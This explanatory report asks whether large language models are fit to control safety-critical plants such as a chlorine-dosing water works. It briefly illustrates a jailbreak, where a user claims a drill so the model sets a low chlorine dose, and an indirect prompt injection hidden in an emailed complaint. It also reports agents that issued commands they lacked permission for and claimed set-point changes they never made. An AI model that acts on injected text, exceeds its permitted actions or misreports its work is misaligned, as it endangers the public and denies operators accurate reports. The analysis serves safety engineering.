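# Can Large Language Models Be Treated as General-Purpose AI for Safety-Critical Control?

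## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue sequences of text, and often images. People can instruct it in ordinary language. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, such as a power grid, a chemical plant, a vehicle or a weapon. Researchers have begun to try out LLMs as controllers for such systems. One argument for doing so is that a model with the breadth to handle law, software and chemistry should be able to handle a plant as well.

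A town water works is a good place to test that argument. It pumps water from a well or river, adds chlorine to kill bacteria, and sends the water to the taps. A person or a machine has to choose the chlorine dose. Organic matter in the water uses up some of the chlorine, and the amount left over, called the residual, shows whether the dose was large enough. If the residual is too low, bacteria may survive. US federal rules also cap the residual at 4.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L), a limit listed in J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels*.

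In May 2000, heavy rain carried bacteria from farm manure into a shallow well that supplied Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. O'Connor (2002), in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, found that the operators routinely used too little chlorine. For more than 20 years, staff had also skipped the chlorine residual test on most days and written made-up figures in the daily log.

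Software connected to the well's instruments would not have skipped the test out of habit. Suppose a utility has a model that can draft its annual report, repair its billing system and explain the chemistry of disinfection better than most of the staff. Whether the ability to do almost any desk task qualifies the model to run the plant depends largely on which part it would run and what safeguards would protect the drinking water if its output were wrong.

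### From text to action

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, written p(next token | all tokens so far). Software then picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe next-token prediction as the original training task and say that developers later add training on human feedback.

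The software usually draws the token at random, in line with the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. Engineers build this in so that the same input does not always give the same response, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies. Suppose the text so far ends with "set the dose, in mg/L, to", and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "2", 0.299 to "3" and 0.001 to "20". A program that requests a dose every minute makes 1,440 draws a day, so it will get "20" more than once a day on average. Engineers can remove most of the randomness by excluding unlikely tokens or always taking the most likely one, but neither setting helps when the most likely token is wrong.

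A large language model's output depends on what the network learned in training and on the contents of its context window, a single sequence with a maximum length. At the water works, the window might hold the utility's instructions, the last hour of sensor readings, a page of the chlorinator manual and the morning's emails. Material outside the window has no effect on the answer.

A model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions. The program looks for commands in an agreed format, such as "set dose 2.1", carries them out, adds the results to the context window and runs the model again. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the combination as an LLM plus a "harness", the surrounding software that supplies data, tools, a sequence of work and safety checks. The agents now spreading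 among office and software workers have access to a user's computer, files and online services (Krebs on Security, 2026). An agent at the water works could use the same model, but it would have access to a pump.

### How a water works controls its chlorine

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that run physical processes. At the water works it includes an analyser that measures the residual, a feed pump that adds chlorine, and a small industrial computer that connects them.

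Together these form a control loop. The analyser takes a reading, the computer compares it with a target, and the pump adds more or less chlorine. A very simple rule for the computer would be:

dose = usual dose + K × (target residual − measured residual)

K, the gain, sets how strongly the controller reacts. With a target of 0.5 mg/L, a reading of 0.3 and a K of 2, the controller adds 0.4 mg/L to the usual dose.

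Choosing K takes care. Ontario required a residual of 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes of contact between chlorine and water. An analyser at the end of that period shows the effect of a change 15 minutes late, so if K is large, the pump will keep adding chlorine in the meantime and overshoot. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes how engineers select a mathematical model of the process, write down objectives and limits, tune the gains and test the result against disturbances. They repeat much of this work when equipment ages or sensors change. The paper's case for LLMs starts from this repeated effort. An ordinary installed controller rarely uses the logs, manuals and standards that accumulate around it, but an LLM can take all of them as input.

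Walkerton also shows why the feedback loop matters more than the dose. O'Connor concluded that the contamination was very likely heavy enough to overwhelm even a chlorine dose that would normally have been correct. Keeping the chlorine residual at 0.5 mg/L would have killed substantially more than 99% of the bacteria, but this requires measuring the residual and raising the dose as the water uses up more chlorine.

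Supervisory control, the level above the loop, sets targets and modes for lower-level controllers instead of moving pumps and valves directly. A supervisor at the water works might raise the target residual before a storm, or switch the supply from one well to another, while the loop keeps running the feed pump.

A safety function brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, but does not determine the right dose. For example, US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require systems that supply unfiltered surface water to have either backup disinfection equipment or an automatic shut-off that stops delivery whenever the disinfectant residual falls below 0.2 mg/L. The shut-off needs only a sensor, a threshold and a valve. It can still do harm, because a town without water cannot fight a fire. Idaho's version of the rule, reprinted by Justia, therefore allows the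 shut-off only where the system can maintain a minimum pressure and an adequate flow for firefighting. Walkerton had two wells besides the contaminated one. O'Connor found that continuous monitors at the contaminated well would have prevented the outbreak, assuming they came with an alarm and, in all probability, an automatic shut-off.

None of this requires AI, and regulators already let some waterworks run unattended. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), which ten US states and Ontario drew up together, set out conditions for unattended surface-water plants. The plant must shut down automatically on every major alarm and may not restart itself afterwards. Staff must be able to run all the equipment by hand, a certified operator must be on standby at all times, and the utility must plan a demonstration period of at least six months.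 (The current edition dates from 2022, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*.) Wisconsin's conditions, in Justia's *Wisconsin Administrative Code*, are similar and include an alarm for chemical feed above or below the desired range. Automation itself is therefore not in dispute, but the proposal to give an LLM a part in it is new.

### Adviser, supervisor or safety function

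People who argue about AI in control rooms often have different jobs in mind.

**As an adviser to a human operator**, the model recommends a dose and a person decides. A commentary in Smart Water Magazine, a trade publication, urges utilities to adopt agents that prepare the decision, present the data and wait for the human expert to say "Go", and gives chemical dosing as an example. A bad recommendation then does harm only if the operator accepts it, so the protection depends on the operator's time, skill and access to an independent reading. If the operator approves every recommendation without checking it, the model in practice sets the dose. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information and lose the ability to run equipment by hand.

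An LLM can act as a **supervisor of ordinary controllers**, choosing their targets or modes without anyone approving each choice. The sewer system that Tian and colleagues simulated comes close to this. One LLM agent collected official weather warnings from the web and a second chose pump actions, so that the pumps could start before the rain did. If a proposed action fails the system's checks, a validated conventional strategy takes over. Over ten real rainfall events in a model of a Chinese city's sewers, flooding and overflow volume fell by 69.1% to 90.6% compared with the existing rules, which switch pumps on at set water levels. The agents improved on those rules by using written warnings and operators' experience, which the rules could not use. Model predictive control, a conventional method that simulates the network ahead of time to find the best action, did better than the agents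 in all ten events. The comparison favored it, however, because the researchers gave it complete knowledge of the state of the sewers, which real utilities lack.

Some researchers remove the ordinary controller too. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), one agent set the power of two heaters on a laboratory rig, and another checked whether each proposal would bring the average temperature closer to its target. A model that controls equipment directly has to respond as fast as the process requires. An independent safety shut-off can still back it up, as it can when a model only supervises.

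When an LLM **holds the safety function**, it decides when to stop the water. Someone might want this because a fixed threshold cannot distinguish contaminated water from a broken analyser, whereas a model could check the reading against the weather and the maintenance notes and avoid a needless shutdown. But there is no separate safeguard if the model is wrong. If the same model also sets the dose, one misreading can cause both the wrong dose and the failure to shut off. Official guidance opposes this use more firmly than any other. CISA and its partners say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

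Evidence that a model can do one of these jobs does not show that it can do another. A model that gives sound advice nine times in ten may save an operator a lot of work, but it would be far too unreliable for a shut-off. Nosrati and colleagues, surveying the use of LLMs in control engineering, describe them as "augmentation mechanisms" that extend what engineers can do rather than replace them. That description fits a model that advises, but does not support giving a model the safety function.

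### Hallucination, jailbreak and prompt injection

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it can occur without an attacker. For example, the model at the water works might cite a page of the manual as permitting a residual of 0.05 mg/L when the manual contains no such provision.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules. For example, an operator tired of complaints about the taste of chlorine might tell the model that the plant is running a drill, to get the model to set a dose below the minimum. The motive is realistic, since Walkerton residents who disliked the taste did at times press the manager to use less chlorine.

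Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. It is indirect when the text is in data that the model reads. For example, a complaint emailed to the utility could include an instruction to halve the dose, which would enter the same context window as the utility's own instructions. The web pages that made the sewer agents useful also come from outside the utility.

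### The main positions

There are roughly three views. Some people think LLMs should never have a safety-critical role. The official guidance comes close to this for safety decisions, though it leaves room for LLMs to give advice. Others would accept an LLM only behind independent safeguards. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, call hallucination an unacceptable liability in closed-loop control, and put fixed limits and a separate forecasting model between an LLM and a simulated water tank. In 15 trials, no physically invalid action reached the tank. The system prevented only five breaches of the tank's level limit, because a filter can only reject bad actions, not supply good ones. A third group would accept an LLM once measurements show that it is as safe as the people or machines it replaces. At Walkerton, that would mean comparing it with a crew that made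 up its readings for 20 years, and with the monitor and shut-off that would have prevented the outbreak.

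## What "general" means and what it does not establish

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He described machines that rival the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. By that standard, a system that could not run a waterworks would not be an AGI. Most later definitions still require broad ability but leave out industrial operations, so a model can meet one of them, or come close, before anyone has tested it in an industrial plant.

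### What the definitions measure

EU law has the loosest test. Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, quoted in the Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The article doesn't specify any task the model must master or set a pass mark, so any leading language model qualifies, even if it would dose chlorine badly. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act also distinguishes the model from an AI system. At the water works, the label would apply to the neural network, not to the combination of network, harness, analyser and pump that determines how much chlorine goes into the water.

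Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, grade AI systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better, a "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A general system must reach a grade on most cognitive tasks to earn it, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues do not specify how many tasks count as "most", but they expect a very high percentage, though probably not 100%. For chlorine dosing, the comparison group would be people who know how to dose chlorine, which is a demanding standard. But a model could fail at dosing and keep its grade, because dosing is only one of many tasks.

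In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reported the same grade for systems from around 2024. Morris's group proposed no benchmark for the levels, so the models of late 2026 have no agreed grade.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests are drawn from the psychology of human intelligence and cover ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. Each is worth 10 percentage points, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper predates the 2026 models, so it does not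 score them.

For a plant, the weights matter more than the total score. Avoiding hallucination is worth 4 of the 100 points, and both models scored zero on it. A model with full marks everywhere else would score 96% and still fail the hallucination tests. Someone who sees only the total could easily miss that failure. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call such a model AGI, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise interprets this kind of definition as requiring parity across the whole profile. The test also omits motor skills and touch, but controlling a chlorinator requires neither.

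In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, set a threshold for general AI that included physical skill and all the cognitive abilities humans have, up to inventing a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. Marcus reproduces the remarks in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, including Hassabis's estimate that such a system was five to ten years away. By August the estimate was two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and check whether it can derive general relativity. Kanchwala (2026) describes the test in *'It's Soon'*.

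Shane Legg separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional human achievements. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his test for minimal AGI. The system must pass a broad suite of typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Legg raised the probability of minimal AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. Both founders therefore still place AGI in the future. Legg's months of hostile searching are closer to safety engineering practice than anything else in these definitions, but the teams look for failures on tasks that most people do, which don't include running a chlorinator.

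### The case that general intelligence is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the main steps of their argument. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They argue that people recognise general intelligence in one another from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that there is no fair reason to demand more of a machine. They add that people credit individual humans with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than there is for current models.

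They also answer the usual objections that models do not set their own goals, have no bodies and hallucinate. They reply that the Oracle of Delphi, pictured as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, did not set its own goals either, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. They add that humans also have false memories and often assert them with confidence.

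Results from the rest of 2026 strengthened the argument considerably. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles designed to measure the learning of new skills, which critics had long said language models could not do. The puzzles come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Its later report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, covers the model OpenAI launched on 3 September. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software adapted to it, and it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

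The change was larger in mathematics. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Inc. Russia reported that the original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that it passed all the main tests in an independent technical review.

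OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this reply as a sign that the word had become a marketing term. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The evidence that Astra meets this definition is thinner. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with many steps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials gave no result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations.

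### What the sceptics can still say

Some objections have become outdated within a year. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the Nature comment by arguing that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, and that their solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombined existing techniques on questions that were sometimes just obscure. The objection about obscurity does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

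They also point out that different processes can produce the same behaviour, which holds however hard the solved problems are. Psychologists once trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds sorted new photographs correctly too, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly about people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin similarly argued on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could in principle give every answer an intelligent person would type, and still have no intelligence. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, which Maudlin considers proper evidence of intelligence rather than bias.

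A water utility needs to know how its controller will behave in untested conditions, not whether a look-up table deserves to be called "intelligent". Good answers in tested conditions are weaker evidence of that behavior when the process that produced them is unfamiliar.

A second weakness is in handling uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Where the evidence was mixed, people often withheld a firm judgment, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The mathematical record does not show whether they do, because those projects relied on a proof checker, rather than the model, to judge whether a proof was valid.

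Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that ARC Prize, which makes ARC-AGI-3, does not regard a near-perfect score on it as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and deterministic and the real world is neither. Real-world events that are not deterministic include a valve sticking and a farmer deciding when to spread manure.

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it carry forward notes that it chose to keep, and 99.9% with the adapted software, which preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next. With the adapted software and the reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%, some 34 points more than it achieved at maximum effort on the standard setup, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Critics' charge that OpenAI inflated the headline seems too harsh, because a person who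 forgot every previous move would also do badly at puzzles, and any real product would use the better software. For an engineer, the result means that a score applies to a model and its harness together, so a utility that buys the model and writes its own harness can't rely on either score.

Memory is another remaining gap. One problem Hassabis listed in April was that models do not automatically update their underlying knowledge when they are given new information. An operator who learns that one well turns cloudy two days after heavy rain will remember it next spring, but a model will have that fact only if a person or program puts it back into the context window.

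### From "general" to "fit to control"

Suppose the Nature authors are right. The argument for handing a plant to a model then runs roughly as follows:

1. Today's best models have general intelligence.
2. A system with general intelligence can do almost any cognitive task, and running a plant is a cognitive task.
3. A system that can do a task will do it whenever the plant needs it done.
4. Society lets people run plants on the strength of their general intelligence, so it should let models do the same.
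5. Therefore today's best models are fit to control plants.

Whether the models have general intelligence depends on the definition. They do by the standard in the Nature article but not by Hassabis's, and nobody has published a 2026 total score on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised. The rest of the argument can be tested without settling this question, so this report grants that the models have general intelligence.

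A system that can do 98 out of 100 tasks can do "almost any task", but running a chlorinator may be one of the two it can't do. The buyer can't tell from a high overall score which tasks are missing, and the gaps are not where experience with people would lead one to look. Hendrycks and colleagues call the profile "jagged". A person who can do calculus can usually also react to a flashing light, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and 3 points out of 10 for speed, the category that includes reaction time.

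Control does not require generality either. A float valve keeps a cistern full and can do nothing else. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, its only skill. In Tian and colleagues' sewer simulation, a conventional controller with better information outperformed the language-model agents.

The weakest step is the inference that a system that can do a task will always do it. Most of the scores above describe typical performance, and the mathematical results describe the best performance. A mathematician can run a model a thousand times, let the proof checker Lean reject 999 failures, and publish the one proof that passes. The failures use computing time but hurt nobody. A water works has no equivalent way to check tomorrow's dose, and it cannot take back water that people have drunk.

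Averages can even favour the wrong controller. Imagine two that both aim for a chlorine residual of 0.8 mg/L. Controller A is normally off by 0.02 mg/L, but for one hour each year it stops dosing and the residual falls to zero. Controller B is normally off by 0.1 mg/L and never lets the residual drop below 0.6. Over the 525,600 minutes of a year, A's average error is

(525,540 × 0.02 + 60 × 0.8) / 525,600 ≈ 0.0201 mg/L

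A beats B five to one on a league table, and A's hour without disinfection raises the average by less than a ten-thousandth of a milligram per litre. A town should still choose B, because one hour without disinfection is long enough for bacteria to make the water unsafe.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an index of generality based on worst-case scores. It divides abilities into families, such as memory and tool use, and scores each family as the minimum of F(π, B) over all the sets of tests B in it, where F(π, B) is the score of agent π on B. This improves on the mean because a model can't make up for a poor result on one set with a brilliant one on another. But the minimum is taken over sets of tests, not single decisions, and it covers only the tests that somebody thought to include. Showing statistically that disastrous decisions are rare enough would take a discouraging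 amount of testing.

A system can also perform worse in deployment than in the laboratory. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best images.

Intelligence alone does not qualify a person to run a plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor operator for a particular facility, after a written examination and an operating test, and the operator has to keep requalifying. An airline pilot who flies one type of jet needs further training and another test before flying a different type. A Nobel laureate in nuclear physics would need the same qualifications to operate a reactor or fly a jet. General intelligence makes a person worth training, but the licence depends on what the person then shows on one machine.

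Walkerton illustrates what happens without the examination. Ontario had certified the two brothers who ran the town's water system as operators on the basis of experience alone, without requiring a course or a test. Despite their ordinary human intelligence and decades of practice, they did not understand the danger of the bacteria that killed residents.

Passing the operator's exam may be weaker evidence of competence for an LLM than for a person. An exam samples a few dozen situations, and examiners rely on long experience of how people who handle those situations handle the rest. They have no such experience with models. A supporter of LLM control might still propose the exam as a test, and a model would probably pass the written part easily. But if its abilities are uneven across similar tasks, it could handle thirty simulated emergencies and fail the thirty-first.

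None of this shows that a model cannot qualify. Morris and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of AGI, make the same distinction between capability and authority. In their scheme, greater capability "unlocks" more autonomous uses but does not determine which one to choose. Even when a very capable system exists, designers may prefer a low level of autonomy, or no AI at all, for safety reasons.

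### "The same can be said about humans"

In February 2025, members of the System Safety mailing list argued over whether language models belonged in safety-critical control. One objected that no prescribed measures exist for assessing an LLM's safety integrity and that even its creators don't understand its behaviour. These concerns matter when a component steers a car towards oncoming traffic at a relative speed of 200 km/h. Jones (2025), in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, gave the same answer to each point: "The same can be said about humans." Nobody can inspect a driver's brain or write a specification for it, yet we still license people to drive. Jones added that ordinary safety engineering also relies on expert opinion and that many traffic engineering rules are not based on research.

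The argument succeeds against excluding language models merely because they are opaque. It is also a reason to question critics' habit of comparing a real model with an ideal operator. Opacity would be a poor reason to keep a crew like Walkerton's if a model measurably did better.

The argument does not excuse models from the precautions that opaque and fallible humans already face. Utilities trust operators without understanding their brains because they examine the operators, limit what they may do alone, and install a shut-off that works even when the operators are asleep. To be consistent, utilities would have to require at least as much for a model, with tests suited to the ways models go wrong.

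Jones's sentence also leaves out a difference between people and models. Human operators are separate individuals, whereas a thousand installations of one model all run the same network.

Suppose that during a storm an analyser sticks at a normal reading, and that one operator in a hundred would fail to notice. If a thousand towns face the same storm with a thousand independent operators, about ten towns will miss the fault. If all thousand towns instead use the same model, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that it has this blind spot, the expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no town fails and a 1% chance that every town does. A country can send bottled water and doctors to ten towns, but it might not be able to help a thousand at once.

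The same reasoning applies to checking. If two operators each miss a fault once in a hundred times, independently of each other, they will both miss it once in ten thousand times. A second copy of a model adds little protection if it has the same blind spot as the first, because both copies will miss the fault about as often as one does.

The contrast between human operators and copies of a model is less sharp than these numbers suggest. Operators read the same manuals and pick up each other's bad habits, as the brothers at Walkerton did. Copies of a model see different data and sample their tokens at random, so their occasional errors will differ even where they share the same weaknesses. Conventional control software also runs as identical copies, but engineers can often read a short program line by line and test every branch, which nobody can do with a large neural network. Once a developer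 repairs a fault in a model, every town can have the repair the same week, whereas a thousand operators would each need retraining. However, the repair also changes the model in the towns where it was working well.

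## How a language model is placed in a control system

Someone has to write the program for the computer at the water works, set its gain and give it a target before it can turn an analyser reading into a chlorine dose. A language model could do any of these jobs, or it could replace the computer and command the pump itself. Du and Chan (2026) surveyed research on all of these arrangements in *Large Language Models in the Loop* and consistently found that the more directly a model's output drives the equipment, the less anyone can prove about how the equipment will behave.

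### Writing and tuning the controller

The most cautious arrangement uses the model only before the plant starts. Du and Chan give the example of LLM4PLC, a system that writes code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Verification software checks the code before anyone installs it. The installed program then runs without the language model, so the model's slowness and randomness no longer matter. If the checks catch a mistake, the only consequence is a delay.

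Models can also choose a controller's settings. Most industrial loops use a PID controller, which extends the simple dosing rule by responding to the present error e, to the error accumulated so far and to its rate of change:

output = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Nosrati and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-R1 for three controller gains that would make a simulated process reach its target in under a second and overshoot by less than 20%. The model proposed 10.25, 48.6 and 1.4. The process was fast enough with these gains, but it overshot by about 20%, at the limit. An engineer can see the overshoot on a plot and ask the model for different gains.

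ControlAgent, described in the same survey, automates the second request. A language model proposes a design, an ordinary Python program calculates its performance, and the model receives a list of the shortcomings and tries again. It succeeded up to 100% of the time on simple stable processes. However, it handles only linear processes that do not change over time. A real pump's maximum speed makes a process nonlinear, and a filter that clogs makes it change over time.

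In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026), a language model designed a complete controller for a simulated gas preheater and suggested its initial settings. A conventional optimisation program then tuned the settings, improving the performance score by about 26.5%. The paper covers only one run on one process, but it suggests that a language model could design the controller's structure and an optimiser could tune its settings.

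In some systems, the model keeps adjusting the controller's gains while the plant runs, based on recent performance figures. Each new setting therefore needs testing before it reaches the plant.

### Choosing targets and planning steps

A supervising model leaves the controller alone and changes its target. Du and Chan favour this arrangement and show what it would take to prove it stable. They write the model's choice as

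chosen target = ideal target + δ

where δ is the model's error. They then assume that large errors are rare, in the sense that the probability of |δ| exceeding any size ε is at most some known β(ε). If the controller's output changes by at most L units for each unit of change in the target, the error in the output is at most L × |δ|. A loop that can absorb disturbances of that size will stay close to where it should be.

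In the dosing rule from the water works, L is the gain K. With a K of 2, a target that is 0.1 mg/L too high adds 0.2 mg/L to the dose, and a misplaced decimal point that turns a target of 0.5 mg/L into 5 adds 9 mg/L. Du and Chan call their result a design template instead of a theorem because nobody knows β for a language model, which can be just as confident when it is wrong. Stability also doesn't guarantee safety, since a stable loop will hold the residual at an unsafe 0.1 mg/L all night if the supervisor sets that target.

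Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested supervising agents on a real air-handling plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In each run, an agent could change one set-point, the target of a lower-level controller, and separate software checked every command against fixed limits. The agents brought the dew point or temperature into the required band in 12 of 14 runs. In the other two, the chamber started warmer than its normal resting temperature, and the researchers could not tell whether the band could be reached.

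The checking software refused 25 of the 61 commands. Fifteen named a set-point that the agent was not allowed to change, nine exceeded a limit on the total change, and one made too large a change in a single step. The agents were less careless than these refusals suggest, because nobody had told them which set-point they could change or what its limits were. Eleven of the 25 refused commands concerned the chilled-water set-point, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature, so the agents were often following sound engineering advice that they had no permission to act on. Their reports were unreliable, though, and in at least four runs they reported set-point changes that they had never made.

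An agent's knowledge of the plant also depends on how engineers provide it. In tests on recorded data, four models avoided the most tempting misjudgment in 60.5% of trials when they had only the names and units of the measurements. With a plant description of about 45,000 characters in the prompt, they avoided it in 80.2%. Records of past incidents also helped when they were in the prompt. When the records were in a searchable journal instead, the models used the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, so a utility cannot assume that a model connected to its archive will search it.

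*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a set-point within its permitted range can still be impossible to reach, for example when the cooling system is already running at full power. It may then be better for the model to reduce production than to request more cooling. The need for such compromises is one of the stronger reasons to use a language model as the supervisor, because choosing them depends on knowledge of the plant that is hard to write as rules.

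Robots need a sequence of steps as well as a target. In SayCan, one of the best-known systems in Du and Chan's survey, a language model breaks a spoken request into skills the robot already has. A second learned component estimates whether each skill would work from the robot's current position and filters out those that would not. Nosrati and colleagues describe a more mathematical version, in which the model writes several candidate plans and a simulator predicts the result of each. The program then picks the plan that minimizes a measure such as distance from the goal plus energy used. The robot carries out the first steps of that plan, and the process repeats. The method can only choose among the plans it receives, so it will pick a bad plan if all of them are bad.

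### Moving the actuators directly

In the most direct arrangement, the model is connected to the heater or valve through only a program that reads its output. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, had five language models control a small heated enclosure this way. Once a minute for about six hours, the model received the inside, outside and target temperatures and replied with a heater power, a fan setting and a short explanation.

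Qwen-3, a model with 14 billion parameters, missed the target temperature by an average of 0.086 °C. The two smallest models kept the system several degrees too cold for most of the experiment, with the fan running and the heater low. Size did not fully explain the results, since Qwen-3 also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is probably much larger. When the researchers let the two best models simulate ten minutes ahead before acting, the models controlled the temperature more smoothly and used less heat.

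When Østensen and colleagues added an instruction to use the heater as little as possible, the average error of Mistral, a mid-sized model, rose to 6.5 °C because it almost stopped heating. They see this as a failure to balance two goals, but their prompt had ranked low heater use above temperature, so Mistral arguably followed its instructions. Qwen-3 kept the error below 0.1 °C by giving temperature more weight than the instruction did. A model given its goals in a prompt has to guess how many degrees of error a kilowatt-hour is worth, which an engineer has to state when writing a cost function.

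Vision-language-action models, which take camera images as input and output robot movements, work in the same position. Google's RT-2 can act in less than a second, but Du and Chan say it has essentially no formal guarantees. They think putting a language model in direct control of a plant is rarely the best choice and is mainly useful for testing what models can do.

### How much delay a loop can tolerate

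A controller that acts on old readings can amplify the variation it is meant to correct. Suppose the chlorine residual rises and falls in a regular wave. The controller responds with a wave of corrections, which passes through the pump and the pipe to the analyser. The corrections cancel the original wave if they arrive at the right moment, but add to it if they arrive half a cycle too late.

Controllers usually correct slow waves strongly and fast ones weakly. At one frequency in between, the correction is as large as the wave that caused it. Engineers call this the crossover frequency and measure it in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π, or about 6.28, radians). The phase margin is how much more the correction could lag at that frequency before it sustained the wave instead of cancelling it.

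A delay of τ seconds makes a wave of frequency ω lag by ω × τ radians. The loop reaches its limit when this lag uses up the whole phase margin, so

longest tolerable delay = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency

A common design target is a margin of 60 degrees, or 1.05 radians. This is a sixth of a full cycle, so the loop can tolerate a delay of up to a sixth of one wave's period.

| Crossover frequency | Time for one full wave | Longest tolerable delay |
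|---|---|---|
| 10 rad/s (a fast mechanical loop) | 0.6 s | about 0.1 s |
| 0.5 rad/s | 13 s | about 2 s |
| 0.01 rad/s (a slow tank) | 10.5 min | about 105 s |

These are the points at which a loop starts to oscillate indefinitely, and a sensible design stays well below them. Holding each answer until the next one arrives also adds to the delay, on top of the model's computing time. If a model takes 3 seconds to answer and starts again as soon as it finishes, each answer stays in force for 3 seconds, which adds about 1.5 seconds on average. The loop then behaves as if the delay were about 4.5 seconds.

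Du and Chan place language models on a timescale of seconds to minutes. That is too slow for the fast loop in the table and, for most models, the middle one, but not for the slow tank or the chlorine loop. The chlorine residual takes 15 minutes to respond. If engineers therefore tune its loop to a crossover of 0.0005 rad/s and still have a 60-degree phase margin, the loop can tolerate a further 35 minutes of delay.

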